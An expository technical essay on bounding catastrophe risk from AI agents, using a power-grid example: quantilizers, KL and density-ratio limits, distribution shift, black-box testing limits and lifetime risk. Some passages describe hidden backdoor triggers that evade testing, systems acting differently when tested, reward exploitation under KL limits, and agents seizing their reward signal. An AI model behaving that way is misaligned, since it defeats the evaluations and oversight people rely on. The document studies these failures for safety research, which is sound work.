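If the world responds to each action as it did before, the same bound applies to consequences: any outcome becomes at most B times as likely, even if it depends partly on luck. This follows from the data processing inequality, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves for a family of measures of how far two distributions differ. But if the world's response changes, the risk can rise even when B is 1, for example because a corroded line now fails whenever someone opens a breaker that used to be safe.

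The converse also holds. If the ratio is unbounded, then for any multiple K, some action or set of actions is more than K times likelier in deployment than in the sample. If that set is the catastrophe, K is too small to bound the increase in its probability. Van Erven and Harremoës prove both directions together by showing that the largest ratio over all classes of actions equals the largest ratio over single actions (or over densities, if actions vary continuously).

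If the agent ever takes an action that the operators never take, the ratio for that action is infinite. But the ratio can be unbounded even when every action was possible before. Suppose daily peak demand follows a bell curve, and a colder winter moves the whole curve up by one standard deviation. Days more than one standard deviation above the old average become about three times as common. Days more than five above it become about 110 times as common, and the factor grows without limit further out. So even a modest shift can leave the ratio with no finite bound B, and the ratio is largest in the tail, where the record has the least data.

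The converse shows that no fixed multiple of the old probability can limit the new one, but it doesn't rule out every guarantee. If the managers knew the exact shift, they could find the class whose probability rises the most. Among classes with a probability of at most 3 in 10,000 under the old curve, this is the top tail, which rises to about 75 in 10,000, a factor of 25. For classes with an old probability of one in a billion, the factor would be about 290. If costs have no ceiling, even knowing the shift doesn't limit the average harm, because harm can grow fast enough along the tail to have a finite average under the old curve and an infinite one under the new.

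Limiting the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the agent's own actions, doesn't give a useful multiple either. Suppose an agent imitates the operators 99% of the time, and otherwise takes an action that they would take once in a billion decisions. Its divergence from the operators is about 0.15, while that of a 0.01-quantilizer can be 4.6. Yet if the rare action is a catastrophe, this agent causes it once in 100 decisions, and the quantilizer at most once in 10 million.

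### The quantilizer as the case B = 1/q

Suppose the operators choose the best action 5% of the time, the second best 20% and the worst 75%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the best action 50% of the time, ten times as often as they do. It takes the second best action the other 50% of the time, 2.5 times as often as they do, and never takes the worst.

Carey proves that the ratio never exceeds 1/q. The only case that needs checking is the action at the threshold, which gets the leftover probability. The actions at or above the threshold have a total probability of at least q under P, so multiplying all their probabilities by 1/q would give a total of at least 1. The leftover probability is therefore at most 1/q times the threshold action's probability under P. So B is at most 1/q, and the quantilizer's guarantee follows from the result above.

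Conversely, Taylor's 2015 proof derives the cap on each action from the guarantee for all cost functions. Suppose the guarantee holds but some action a* has D(a*) > P(a*)/q. Let the cost be 1/P(a*) for this action and zero for all others. The reference behaviour then has an expected cost of P(a*)/P(a*) = 1, while the agent's is D(a*)/P(a*), which is more than 1/q. This contradicts the guarantee, so no such action exists.

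A quantilizer makes each action it can take exactly 1/q times as likely as it is for the operators, except the action at the threshold. The probability of a catastrophe rises by at most this factor, and the actual change depends on how much of that probability lies in the top fraction q of actions. If 1% of the operators' catastrophic probability lies in the top 1% of actions, a 0.01-quantilizer is exactly as dangerous as they are. If all of it lies there, because the cheapest decisions are the reckless ones, the quantilizer is 100 times as dangerous.

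This part of the guarantee requires neither a list of catastrophes nor a clean sample. A designer might leave off such a list a danger that MIRI describes, which is that an agent told only to do well enough might build an unrestricted optimizer to do the job for it. If the operators would build such an optimizer once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10 million, whether or not anyone has thought of the danger.

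The guarantee requires access to the true reference distribution. One way to get it is to ask 100 operators to independently propose a decision for the same situation, and have the agent carry out the cheapest proposal. On average, an action a appears 100·P(a) times among the proposals, and the agent picks it no more often than it appears, so B is at most 100. This works even if nobody can write P down, but it takes 100 human decisions for each one the agent carries out. A company would be tempted to replace the operators with a model trained on the record, but the cap would then be relative to the model's distribution instead of the operators'. Carey's quantilizers had the same limitation, since they had only sampled demonstrations to learn from.

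The two sources of shift multiply. If the new winter makes no situation more than five times as common, and a 0.01-quantilizer chooses within each situation, B can reach 5 × 100 = 500. The grid's ceiling is then 15% for a single decision, without accounting for repeated decisions.

### Tests that follow the wrong mix

Engineers who test nuclear protection systems face the first kind of shift. These systems must shut the reactor down in response to several kinds of incident, and the safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that tests contain these incidents in the same proportions as real operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculated what happens when the proportions differ.

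In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of incident, with only six tests of the rarest kind. If the proportions match those of real incidents, the ceiling on the failure probability is 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Suppose the rarest kind makes up 10.2% of real incidents instead of 0.2%. B is then 10.2/0.2 = 51, and the ceiling rises to 5.1%, about what 59 passed tests would give. An exact calculation gives 4.0%. At the same confidence level, six passed tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% for the rarest kind, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%.

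The engineers can remedy this with fairly few extra tests. Another 300 tests of the rarest kind would bring the ceiling down to 0.22%. If they added 300 tests of every kind, the original ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would hold even if the share of any kind were up to ten percentage points higher than they expected. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, about 3,000 tests of each kind, or 15,000 in all, would keep the same ceiling for any mix. So engineers who can list the kinds of situation don't have to know B in advance, but they do have to assume that the mix within each kind stays the same and that the list is complete.

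### When the dangerous condition is hidden

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers testers who see only a system's outputs and can't list the situations that matter. The system behaves like a safe one except under some hidden condition, which has probability ε in testing and δ in deployment. (This δ is unrelated to the confidence level.) For example, a self-driving car might rarely encounter snow in testing but encounter it on nearly every trip in deployment.

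Losses run from 0 to 1, and L is the difference between the average loss under the hidden condition and the average loss otherwise. After m random tests, any method of estimating the loss in deployment has a worst-case expected error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof again compares two worlds, one with a safe system and one with an unsafe system. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test meets the hidden condition, and the two systems produce the same results. But their losses in deployment differ by at least δL, so an estimate that is close for one system is far off for the other. Averaging the error over the two systems gives a somewhat stronger bound than the one stated.

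Suppose the grid's hidden condition occurs in 1 in 10,000 recorded decisions but half of those in deployment, and that the agent causes a catastrophe always and only under this condition. With 10,000 random tests, the worst-case expected error is at least 0.5 × 0.368/4, or 4.6 percentage points. With 100,000 tests, the lower bound for this particular condition falls below 1 in 100,000. But if the managers don't know how often the condition occurs in testing, and know only that the density ratio B is at most 5,000, its probability might be 1 in 100,000 in testing and 5% in deployment. The lower bound with 100,000 tests is then 0.46 percentage points, so ten times as many tests have reduced it tenfold. The upper bound of 3B/n from the density ratio shrinks at the same rate, so a better analysis could improve the constant but not the dependence on B and n.

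Even if testers choose each test in light of earlier results, the worst-case expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). Srivastava shows this using a random rule that marks each possible input as dangerous with probability ε, in such a way that the answers to earlier tests don't help in choosing the next.

This result is much weaker because it contains ε where the other bound has δ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, L = 1 and 1,000 chosen tests, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Srivastava explains that the construction can't do better because the random rule marks inputs without regard to where they will occur, so the dangerous share averages ε in deployment too. For δ to be much larger than ε, whatever determines the inputs in deployment has to be connected to the danger in a way the tester can't foresee.

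Srivastava uses cryptography to build such a connection. The system misbehaves only on inputs that contain the solution to a puzzle, and solving the puzzle requires a secret key. An attacker with the key can make every input in deployment dangerous, so δ is 1, while a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding a dangerous input. The result relies on standard but unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, and it fails if the tester can generate puzzles together with their solutions. Ordinary ignorance can have a similar effect. Suppose a car fails in only one of a million combinations of road and weather, and its owner happens to drive in that one. A set of 1,000 well-chosen tests would probably miss the failure unless the tester knew where the owner lived.

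Srivastava notes that these worst cases don't imply that typical trained systems contain hidden conditions. A system may also behave differently because it detects a test, in which case more tests of the same kind reveal little.

Access to the inside of the system changes the problem if the testers also have samples from deployment. Suppose a *probe*, a detector that reads the system's internal state, recognizes the hidden condition 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. By Srivastava's formula, the testers then need about 62,000 samples from testing and as many from deployment to estimate the loss to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula doesn't contain ε, but someone still has to measure how harmful the system is under the hidden condition, and a test sample may contain no examples of that condition. The managers could instead assume the worst about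 every such case. They would then need only the probe's estimate of δ, which takes about 1,200 deployment samples for the same precision.

If harm in deployment is recognizable, a sample from deployment solves the problem without any probe. After 10,000 clean decisions by the agent in the new winter, the ceiling is 3 in 10,000 and B no longer matters. But the region bears the risk while the company collects the sample. Engineers could instead review decisions that the agent proposes but doesn't carry out, though they would then have to predict a catastrophe rather than just recognize one after it happens.

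### Worlds that look alike

The managers may have no outcomes from the new winter but a good forecast of the situations in it. Learning theorists call the corresponding problem *domain adaptation*. A learner gets labelled examples from one distribution, here the record with its outcomes, and unlabelled examples from another, here the forecast situations. It then has to predict the missing labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that people make to justify this:

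1. *Covariate shift*: the same action in the same situation has the same outcome in both worlds.
2. *Closeness*: the two distributions give similar probabilities to every set on which two rules from a chosen family disagree.
3. *Joint fit*: a single rule from that family is nearly always right in both worlds.

Earlier work had shown that closeness and joint fit together are enough. Covariate shift is the most popular of the three assumptions, but Ben-David and colleagues prove that combining it with only one of the others is not enough. For any learning method and any number of examples, some case satisfies both assumptions, yet the method has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the new labels wrong.

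One of their constructions can be adapted to the grid. Suppose the operators set a generator only to odd numbers of megawatts, all of which are safe, and the agent will use only even numbers. Any range of outputs contains nearly the same share of both, so the two distributions look almost identical when compared by ranges. Covariate shift holds too, because no setting is used by both the operators and the agent, so none can have a different outcome under each. But the record would be the same whether the even settings were all safe or all catastrophic.

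A known value of B rules this case out. If B were 20, the operators would have to use even settings at least a twentieth of the time, so a record of 10,000 decisions would contain about 500 of them or more. The impossibility proofs use pairs of distributions that don't overlap at all, so their B is infinite. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a very small overlap wouldn't change the phenomena in their examples. The managers need enough overlap for the record to contain the actions the agent will take.

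Giving more weight to the recorded examples that look most like the new world can help or hurt. Ben-David and colleagues construct two cases that a learner can't tell apart from its data. In one, reweighting replaces a rule that is always wrong in the new world with one that is always right, and in the other it does the reverse. If the record contains no catastrophes, reweighting changes nothing, since every entry has the same label whatever its weight.

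Certifying safety is easier than learning in one respect, because the managers have only one rule to check, that no decision is catastrophic. The rule's error rate under P is the probability of catastrophe, and B limits how much that probability can grow when the distribution changes. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that the sample a learner needs can keep growing with the number of possible situations, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related.

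*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a more recent approach, *testable learning with distribution shift*, in which a learner must either produce a rule with low error or reject the sample from the new distribution. The company could similarly compare the forecast situations with the record and keep the agent switched off if they differ too much. But such a test is tied to a family of rules, and if that family contains only ranges, the test cannot distinguish odd settings from even ones.

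### Can anyone know B in a new world?

When the shift comes from the agent's own choices, the designers set the cap on B. For a quantilizer, they choose q, and B is at most 1/q provided they have the true P. Nobody sets B when the world changes, and samples can't put an upper limit on it. Suppose a situation has a probability of one in a million in the new winter and one in a trillion in the old record. B would then be at least a million, but 10,000 draws from each distribution would almost certainly not include that situation.

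Such a rare situation does little damage to the certificate, because the managers can treat it separately. If all but a share η of deployment has a ratio of at most B, then

D(A) ≤ B·P(A) + η.

With η at one in a million, the added risk is negligible. The managers therefore need B only for the bulk of what the agent will do, but they need a reason to believe that η is small. Sampling can provide that reason if the situations fall into a few broad kinds that recur. If every situation is a unique combination of weather, load and equipment, the two samples will share no situations, and the managers will need a model of how the ratio varies from one situation to another.

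Outside knowledge can help with familiar changes. For example, decades of weather records may show how much more often cold snaps occur in a bad winter. Even then, a small uncertainty about how often a rare situation occurs can raise the ceiling a lot. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of an incident that engineers expect in one of a million demands, with an uncertainty of 1 in 10,000. The true share could be 101 times the expected one, and the ceiling could rise by the same factor.

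When something is entirely new, such as the region's first wind farm, P assigns probability zero to the situations it creates, so no finite B exists. The company could keep the agent's own B finite by leaving these situations to the operators, but the operators are new to wind farms too, so their clean record is no evidence of how they would handle one.

The relative guarantee is less affected by the change in distribution. If the agent quantilizes what the operators would do in the new situation, it is at most 1/q times as dangerous as they would be there, however strange the situation is. The managers can no longer rely on the figure of 3 in 10,000, but the 1/q bound still applies as long as the operators are present to propose decisions.

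## When the reference behaviour is itself learned from the sample

Asking 100 operators for proposals on every decision would cost more than the agent could save. The company is more likely to train a model on its 10,000 recorded decisions and let the agent choose among the model's proposals. Let P̂ be the model's distribution. A quantilizer built on the model takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the model would, so its probability of causing a catastrophe A is at most P̂(A)/q. But the clean record limits P(A), the probability that the operators themselves would cause A, and P̂(A) can be higher.

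Suppose the operators would never take some action X, because everyone in the trade knows that it kills people. A record of 10,000 of their decisions doesn't contain X, but there would be a 37% chance of that even if they took X once in 10,000 decisions. A statistician who starts by treating every value of X's probability as equally likely would, after n decisions without X, put the chance that the next one is X at 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 10,002 here. So suppose the model gives X a probability of 1 in 10,000. If X ranks in the top 1% of actions, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it once in 100 decisions. That is exactly 100 times as often as the model would, so the cap holds, but the density ratio relative to the operators is infinite because they never take X.

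The builder can't solve this by giving zero probability to everything outside the record, because the operators will keep doing new things, most of them harmless. Standard training also penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each decision in the data, so the penalty would be infinite if even one of those decisions had probability zero.

The managers could instead test the model. If engineers review 10,000 of its proposals and find none that would be catastrophic, P̂(A) is below 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and the quantilizer's ceiling is 3%. The engineers would have to foresee harm, and they would also need proposals from the same kinds of situation that the agent will face, which are hardest to cover when they have never occurred before.

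### Close to the model, far from the operators

Many designers limit an agent's average departure from a model instead of capping each action. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the agent's own actions:

KL(D‖P) = Σ D(a) ln(D(a)/P(a)).

Natural logarithms give the divergence in *nats*, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). It is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite if D ever takes an action that P never takes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes how developers use the divergence to train language models. They train a model to earn high scores for its outputs, and subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the model's divergence from the *base model*, which had learned only to predict text.

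KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the example above, KL(P‖P̂) is about 0.0001 nats, because the model assigns nearly the right probability to everything the operators do. But KL(P̂‖P) is infinite, because the model sometimes does X, which the operators never do. Training on the record reduces KL(P‖P̂), whereas safety depends on the agent's divergence from the operators, KL(D‖P). *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that demonstrations alone aren't enough to calculate the agent's divergence from the expert, because the expert's probabilities are unknown.

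Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give a simple example showing that an agent close to a model of its operators need not be close to the operators, even when the operators are close to the model. For any small ε, suppose the operators never do X, while the model and the agent both do it with probability ε/2. The agent's divergence from the model is then zero and the operators' divergence from the model is less than ε, but the agent's divergence from the operators is infinite.

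In this counterexample, the agent does X only ε/2 of the time, but it can do X more often if the designer lets it diverge from the model. A 0.01-quantilizer can diverge from its model by up to 4.6 nats. If the designer imposes only that limit, and the model gives X a probability of 1 in 10,000, the agent may do X 57% of the time.

### After an event that has never happened before

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal *Bayesian imitator*. Its hypotheses about the operators are all the computer programs that output probabilities for the next action. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. After each recorded action, the imitator multiplies every program's weight by the probability that program gave the action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. It predicts the next action by taking the weighted average of the programs' predictions.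 This procedure, known as Solomonoff induction, cannot be run on any computer, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded prediction.

Let U be the agent's goal, which assigns each possible history a value between 0 and 1. An event E is any set of histories, such as those in which wind has just supplied most of the region's power. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Suppose E now happens for the first time, and choose any value v below the best that the agent could expect from here on. The theorem states that some policy has an expected value above v and only a small divergence from the imitator over the whole rest of the agent's life. By the proof, the divergence is at most

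Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits,

where ξ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far and d is a small constant. (The bound in the theorem's statement is about twice as large.)

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any program s that might describe the operators. Write a second program, s′, that copies s until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. This takes at most Δ extra bits, so s′ starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s.
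2. Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions. The record therefore changes their weights by the same factor, however long it is.
3. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight is on programs that predict that the operators will now pursue U. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the density ratio is never more than Δ bits, so its average isn't either.

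The two-world argument applies here too, with a pair of worlds for every hypothesis. If Δ is 20, the imitator may assign a probability of only about one in a million to the operators suddenly pursuing U. But an agent with a divergence budget of 20 bits, or 14 nats, can pursue U with certainty. It can copy the imitator without using any of the budget until something new happens, and then use all of it.

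The bound has no term that tightens as the training data grows. The history enters through v·ξ, but v can be chosen to make this product a round number that takes few bits to write. More data helps only because simple events occur, leaving events with higher K(E). Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

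Their proof uses events of the form "this is step T", which are about as complex as the number T. Some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions, so there is always a fairly simple event ahead. That event may be very far ahead, so the result is less relevant to an agent that will make only a million decisions. A cruder argument is enough for such an agent. Writing T takes about log2 T bits plus a small overhead, so the first decision after the 10,000 in the record is an unprecedented event that takes about 14 bits plus that overhead to describe. If the record were a thousand times longer, describing the first new decision would take only about 10 more bits.

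Whether such a policy is dangerous depends on the goal. Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that could seize control of their own reward signal. For these agents, unsafe strategies may be the only way to keep the reward near its maximum. But if the cheapest way to run the grid is also safe, a policy that runs it that way does no harm.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, which they described in 2024 as nearly state of the art. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and an agent built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward, and it received a higher reward when a separate program rated the student's reply as more positive. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of up to 10 nats in some runs and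 20 in others.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more rewards. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget on the first few silences, then needed little more to continue. The 10-nat agents couldn't force empty replies as reliably, but used almost their whole budget trying. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral's to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

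A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 comparable human conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student's apologies with silence. If they are right, the agents stayed within 10 nats of the model but diverged from human behaviour by more than 10 nats. Their estimate seems plausible, but it is a guess rather than a measurement.

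Doubling the length of the conversations without changing the total budget halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. A low divergence per token therefore gives little assurance if the conversation is long.

The evidence comes from one model, one task and seven training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. They acknowledge that Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the full failure described in the theorem. The experiment also didn't test their claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

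No direct replication seems to have appeared since. The peer-reviewed version by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still states that all cutting-edge language models use a KL penalty relative to a predictive base model, but this is out of date. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without any KL penalty, and calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a model moves but does not correct the reward. Where developers still use the penalty, its weight may be tiny. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a weight of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

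Related experiments have had mixed results. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very small models, in which each symbol depends only on the previous one, to produce valid outputs under a KL penalty. With a weak penalty, 99.6% of the outputs were valid, but they were concentrated on a narrow set of the valid possibilities. The models' *total variation distance* from the target distribution, the largest difference in the probability of any event, averaged 0.70, although models of the same kind could have reached 0.36. By contrast, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that KL-constrained training of a model with 6.9 billion parameters stayed stable and the model diverged little from its reference, while every variant trained without a reference model over-optimized the reward and failed to outperform the baseline model. A KL limit can therefore prevent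 some failures, even though it doesn't keep an agent's behaviour close to that of people.

A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples (slightly altered images that fool a classifier). The commenter suggested requiring both each token and a summary of the conversation to look normal. A summary of a lesson with a silent teacher would look odd to a person, but the commenter wasn't sure a model would give it a low probability.

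### Are real networks so open-minded?

One objection to the theorem is that trained networks are not ideal Bayesian imitators, and may be far more confident than one in new situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts at simulated tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. In situations unlike the demonstrations, where the networks should have been most uncertain, the range of actions they predicted shrank almost to a single action. A KL penalty relative to such a network becomes enormous for any other action.

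An overconfident model removes the freedom that Cohen and colleagues' agent exploits, but it doesn't make the agent safe. After a new event, the model might be almost certain of an action that the operators would never take, and an agent that stays close to the model would then take it nearly every time. Rudner and colleagues replaced the networks with models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations, and their agents learned much better, but the theorem's argument depends on that same uncertainty.

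Language models give some probability to things their source would rarely produce. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used a language model to generate an artificial language in which they could calculate every sentence's true probability. They trained other models on a million sentences from it. These models gave too little probability to other sentences from the language, especially rare ones, and tended to give too much to ill-formed sentences. More training data reduced the underestimates but did not eliminate them.

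The KL divergence an agent needs to exploit such errors depends on how improbable the behaviour is under the model. Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that a reward model would score undeservedly high. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but raise the average reward by only about 0.026. With a similar divergence, Cohen and colleagues' agents could stay silent for much of a conversation. The two experiments used different models and rewards, but the contrast fits the idea that simple oddities require much less divergence than complicated ones.

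### Capping the ratio instead of the average

The theorem affects a quantilizer much less than an agent with only a KL limit. Suppose the agent chooses among whole courses of action, and the imitator gives the reward-seeking one a probability of 2^(−20). A 0.01-quantilizer can raise that probability only to about 1 in 10,000, while an agent with a KL limit of 4.6 nats can raise it to 38%.

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places both limits in one family of measures, with KL divergence at one end and the logarithm of the largest density ratio at the other. An agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty on the largest ratio is a quantilizer. An agent penalized with any weaker measure in the family may make some actions far more likely than the reference does. The post's example is an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not by human methods, so its model of how a person fills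 in the grid rarely produces a solution. A quantilizer based on this model will usually fail too, unless the penalty is very weak, while an agent with a KL penalty may solve the puzzle in a way that no person would.

A limit on the average density ratio over the agent's own actions falls between the two ends. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this average to measure how well the reference data cover an agent's behaviour. The average minus one is the *chi-squared divergence*. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits the same line of work with showing that a penalty on this divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the average ratio is at most C, the agent's probability of X is at most the square root of the product of C and the model's probability of X.

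The table shows how often an agent may do X under comparable limits.

| Limit relative to the model | Model does X once in 10,000 | Model does X once in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of 100 | 1% | 0.00001% |
| Average ratio of 100 | 10% | 0.03% |
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 57% | 25% |

KL limits can also fail when the reference is perfect. Kwa and colleagues consider rewards with *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are not very rare under the reference. An agent can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence from the reference by seeking extreme values a tiny fraction of the time. If those values are errors in the reward, the agent may do no more real good than the reference. When they tested two reward models, the scores mostly appeared to have light tails, so this failure may not affect current systems.

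Total variation distance is a worse choice than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with a limit on total variation distance makes an action more likely only if that action is optimal for the stated goal, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the operators. If the optimal actions are the dangerous ones, they receive all the added probability. A KL limit at least excludes any action that has zero probability under the reference. Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL limit but replace the imitator with one that asks for help when unsure.

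A cap on the largest ratio is the safest of these limits, but it doesn't correct errors in the model. If the model wrongly gives X a probability of 1% after some new event, a 0.01-quantilizer may do X every time.

### Quantilizers built on generative models

A *generative model*, such as a language model, produces new examples that resemble its training data. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by describing a task to such a model, asking how a good person would do it, sampling many answers and keeping the best. *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this practical with a language model that has had no reinforcement learning, provided one trusts the model to predict the safe distribution, but expects the resulting quantilizer to perform poorly.

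*Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives reasons to doubt that this design offers much. With a single draw, the system is about as capable and safe as an ordinary good person. As the number of draws increases, it finds better answers, but they are less and less typical of people. If asked for a biologist's research plan, the model might imitate a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The design also needs a lot of computing power, since 100 draws only let the designer select from the best 1%, and a larger model might achieve more with the same computing power.

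One reply to the post argues that quantilizers should be compared with systems that don't start from a generative model, and that a quantilizer can be safer than those systems if the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. It presents unsafe training data as a bigger concern than the filtering. The grid company's clean record is some evidence that its data are safe, but a model trained on general text has also learned from descriptions of sabotage.

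The grid company may face a more basic problem if almost every operator would make the same decision in a given situation. A perfect model would propose that decision nearly every time, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from and no way to save money. An imperfect model would propose a wider range of decisions, but that range would reflect its uncertainty about the operators. With that model, the quantilizer would save money mostly by choosing decisions the operators would not have made.

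## Long deployments: how small risks per action add up

The ceiling of 3 in 10,000 applies to a single action, but an agent that runs a power grid may take 10,000 actions in a few months. The agent's *horizon*, T, is the number of actions it takes over its whole deployment. The managers care about the lifetime risk, the probability that at least one of those T actions causes a catastrophe.

If each action causes a catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others, all T actions are safe with probability (1 − p)^T. The lifetime risk is therefore

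1 − (1 − p)^T.

With p at 0.0003 and T at 10,000, this comes to 95%. So even if the agent imitates the operators exactly, the certificate does not rule out a 95% chance of catastrophe over the next 10,000 decisions.

Real decisions often depend on each other, but by the union bound the lifetime risk is still at most Tp. For small risks, this is nearly the same as the exact formula for independent actions. To keep the lifetime risk below 1% over a million actions, the managers need p to be below 1 in 100 million. Showing this takes a record of about 300 million clean decisions, which is 300 times as long as the deployment. A 0.01-quantilizer can be 100 times as dangerous per action as the operators, so it would need a record 30,000 times as long as the deployment.

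### When nobody knows the risk per action

One reply is that this calculation treats p as if it were known to be 0.0003, which is only its ceiling. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what to expect when the risk is uncertain. They considered a program that has run for a time t0 without failing. They assumed that it fails at a constant but unknown rate, and treated all rates as equally likely beforehand. The probability that it survives for a further time t is then

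t0/(t0 + t).

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running for that long again. The same argument applies to separate decisions. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the chance of T more clean decisions after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + T + 1). For the grid, the chance of another 10,000 clean decisions is almost exactly 50%, compared with 5% if p is at its ceiling.

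The reply helps less when the managers want a low lifetime risk. For a 99% chance of getting through a million actions without a catastrophe, they would still need about 99 million clean decisions instead of 300 million. Littlewood and Strigini note that someone with no prior knowledge who wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a billion hours without failure must first watch it run that long without failing.

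The answer also depends on the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that theirs is rather unrealistic. The Jeffreys prior raises the chance of another 10,000 clean decisions to about 71%. A more optimistic prior would raise it further, but the result would then come mostly from the prior rather than the test. In one of their examples, an observer must give a program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before testing begins in order to give it even odds after a clean test of 1,000 hours.

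Whatever the probability p of a catastrophe on each decision, there is at most a 25% chance that 10,000 independent decisions produce no catastrophe and the next 10,000 produce at least one. This bound does not require a prior over p.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who cite them for a fixed limit, such as 10^-4, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on how much evidence people can practically gather, and faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then is whether the simulation and the software that checks its results can be trusted.

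The company might instead expand the agent's role in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, study this approach for self-driving vehicles. They calculate a "confidence horizon", how much further a system can operate before the chance of a mishap reaches an accepted limit. Each stage completed without a mishap extends this horizon.

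With the uniform prior and a 1% limit on each stage's risk, the grid's first stage would be about 101 decisions long, and each clean stage would make the next about 1% longer. But reaching a million decisions would take about 459 stages, and the chance that all of them are clean is about 1%. Bishop and colleagues get longer stages by starting with some confidence that the system is safe. That confidence has to come from evidence other than the system's operation.

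### One hidden fault or many separate accidents

The lifetime risk also depends on whether the actions share a source of risk. Suppose an agent's first action has a 0.0003 chance of causing a catastrophe. This could be because every action carries an independent risk of 0.0003, or because there is a 1% chance that the software contains a fault that gives each action a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. Over 10,000 actions, the lifetime risk is about 95% in the first case and 1% in the second. In the second case it can never exceed 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the software has no fault.

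Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the general formula. If w is the probability that the software has no fault, and f is the probability that faulty software fails on one action, the chance of surviving T actions is

w + (1 − w)(1 − f)^T.

The first term doesn't shrink as T grows. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. The rules require that an aircraft type have no catastrophic failure in its whole life, which may be a billion flights, although flight tests might cover only a thousand. Such a requirement makes sense only if careful development can give high confidence that there is no fault. The grid operators' record can't give the company that confidence about its agent, because the agent's software never ran during those 10,000 decisions.

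Backups also fail to protect against shared faults. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, imagines someone who keeps data on hard drives, each with an even chance of failing in any year. If the owner adds one drive a year and replaces those that fail, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever. But if there is any constant yearly chance of losing all the drives at once, the data will eventually be lost. Similarly, installing the agent in 50 regions spreads the risk of separate accidents, but a software fault would be present in all 50.

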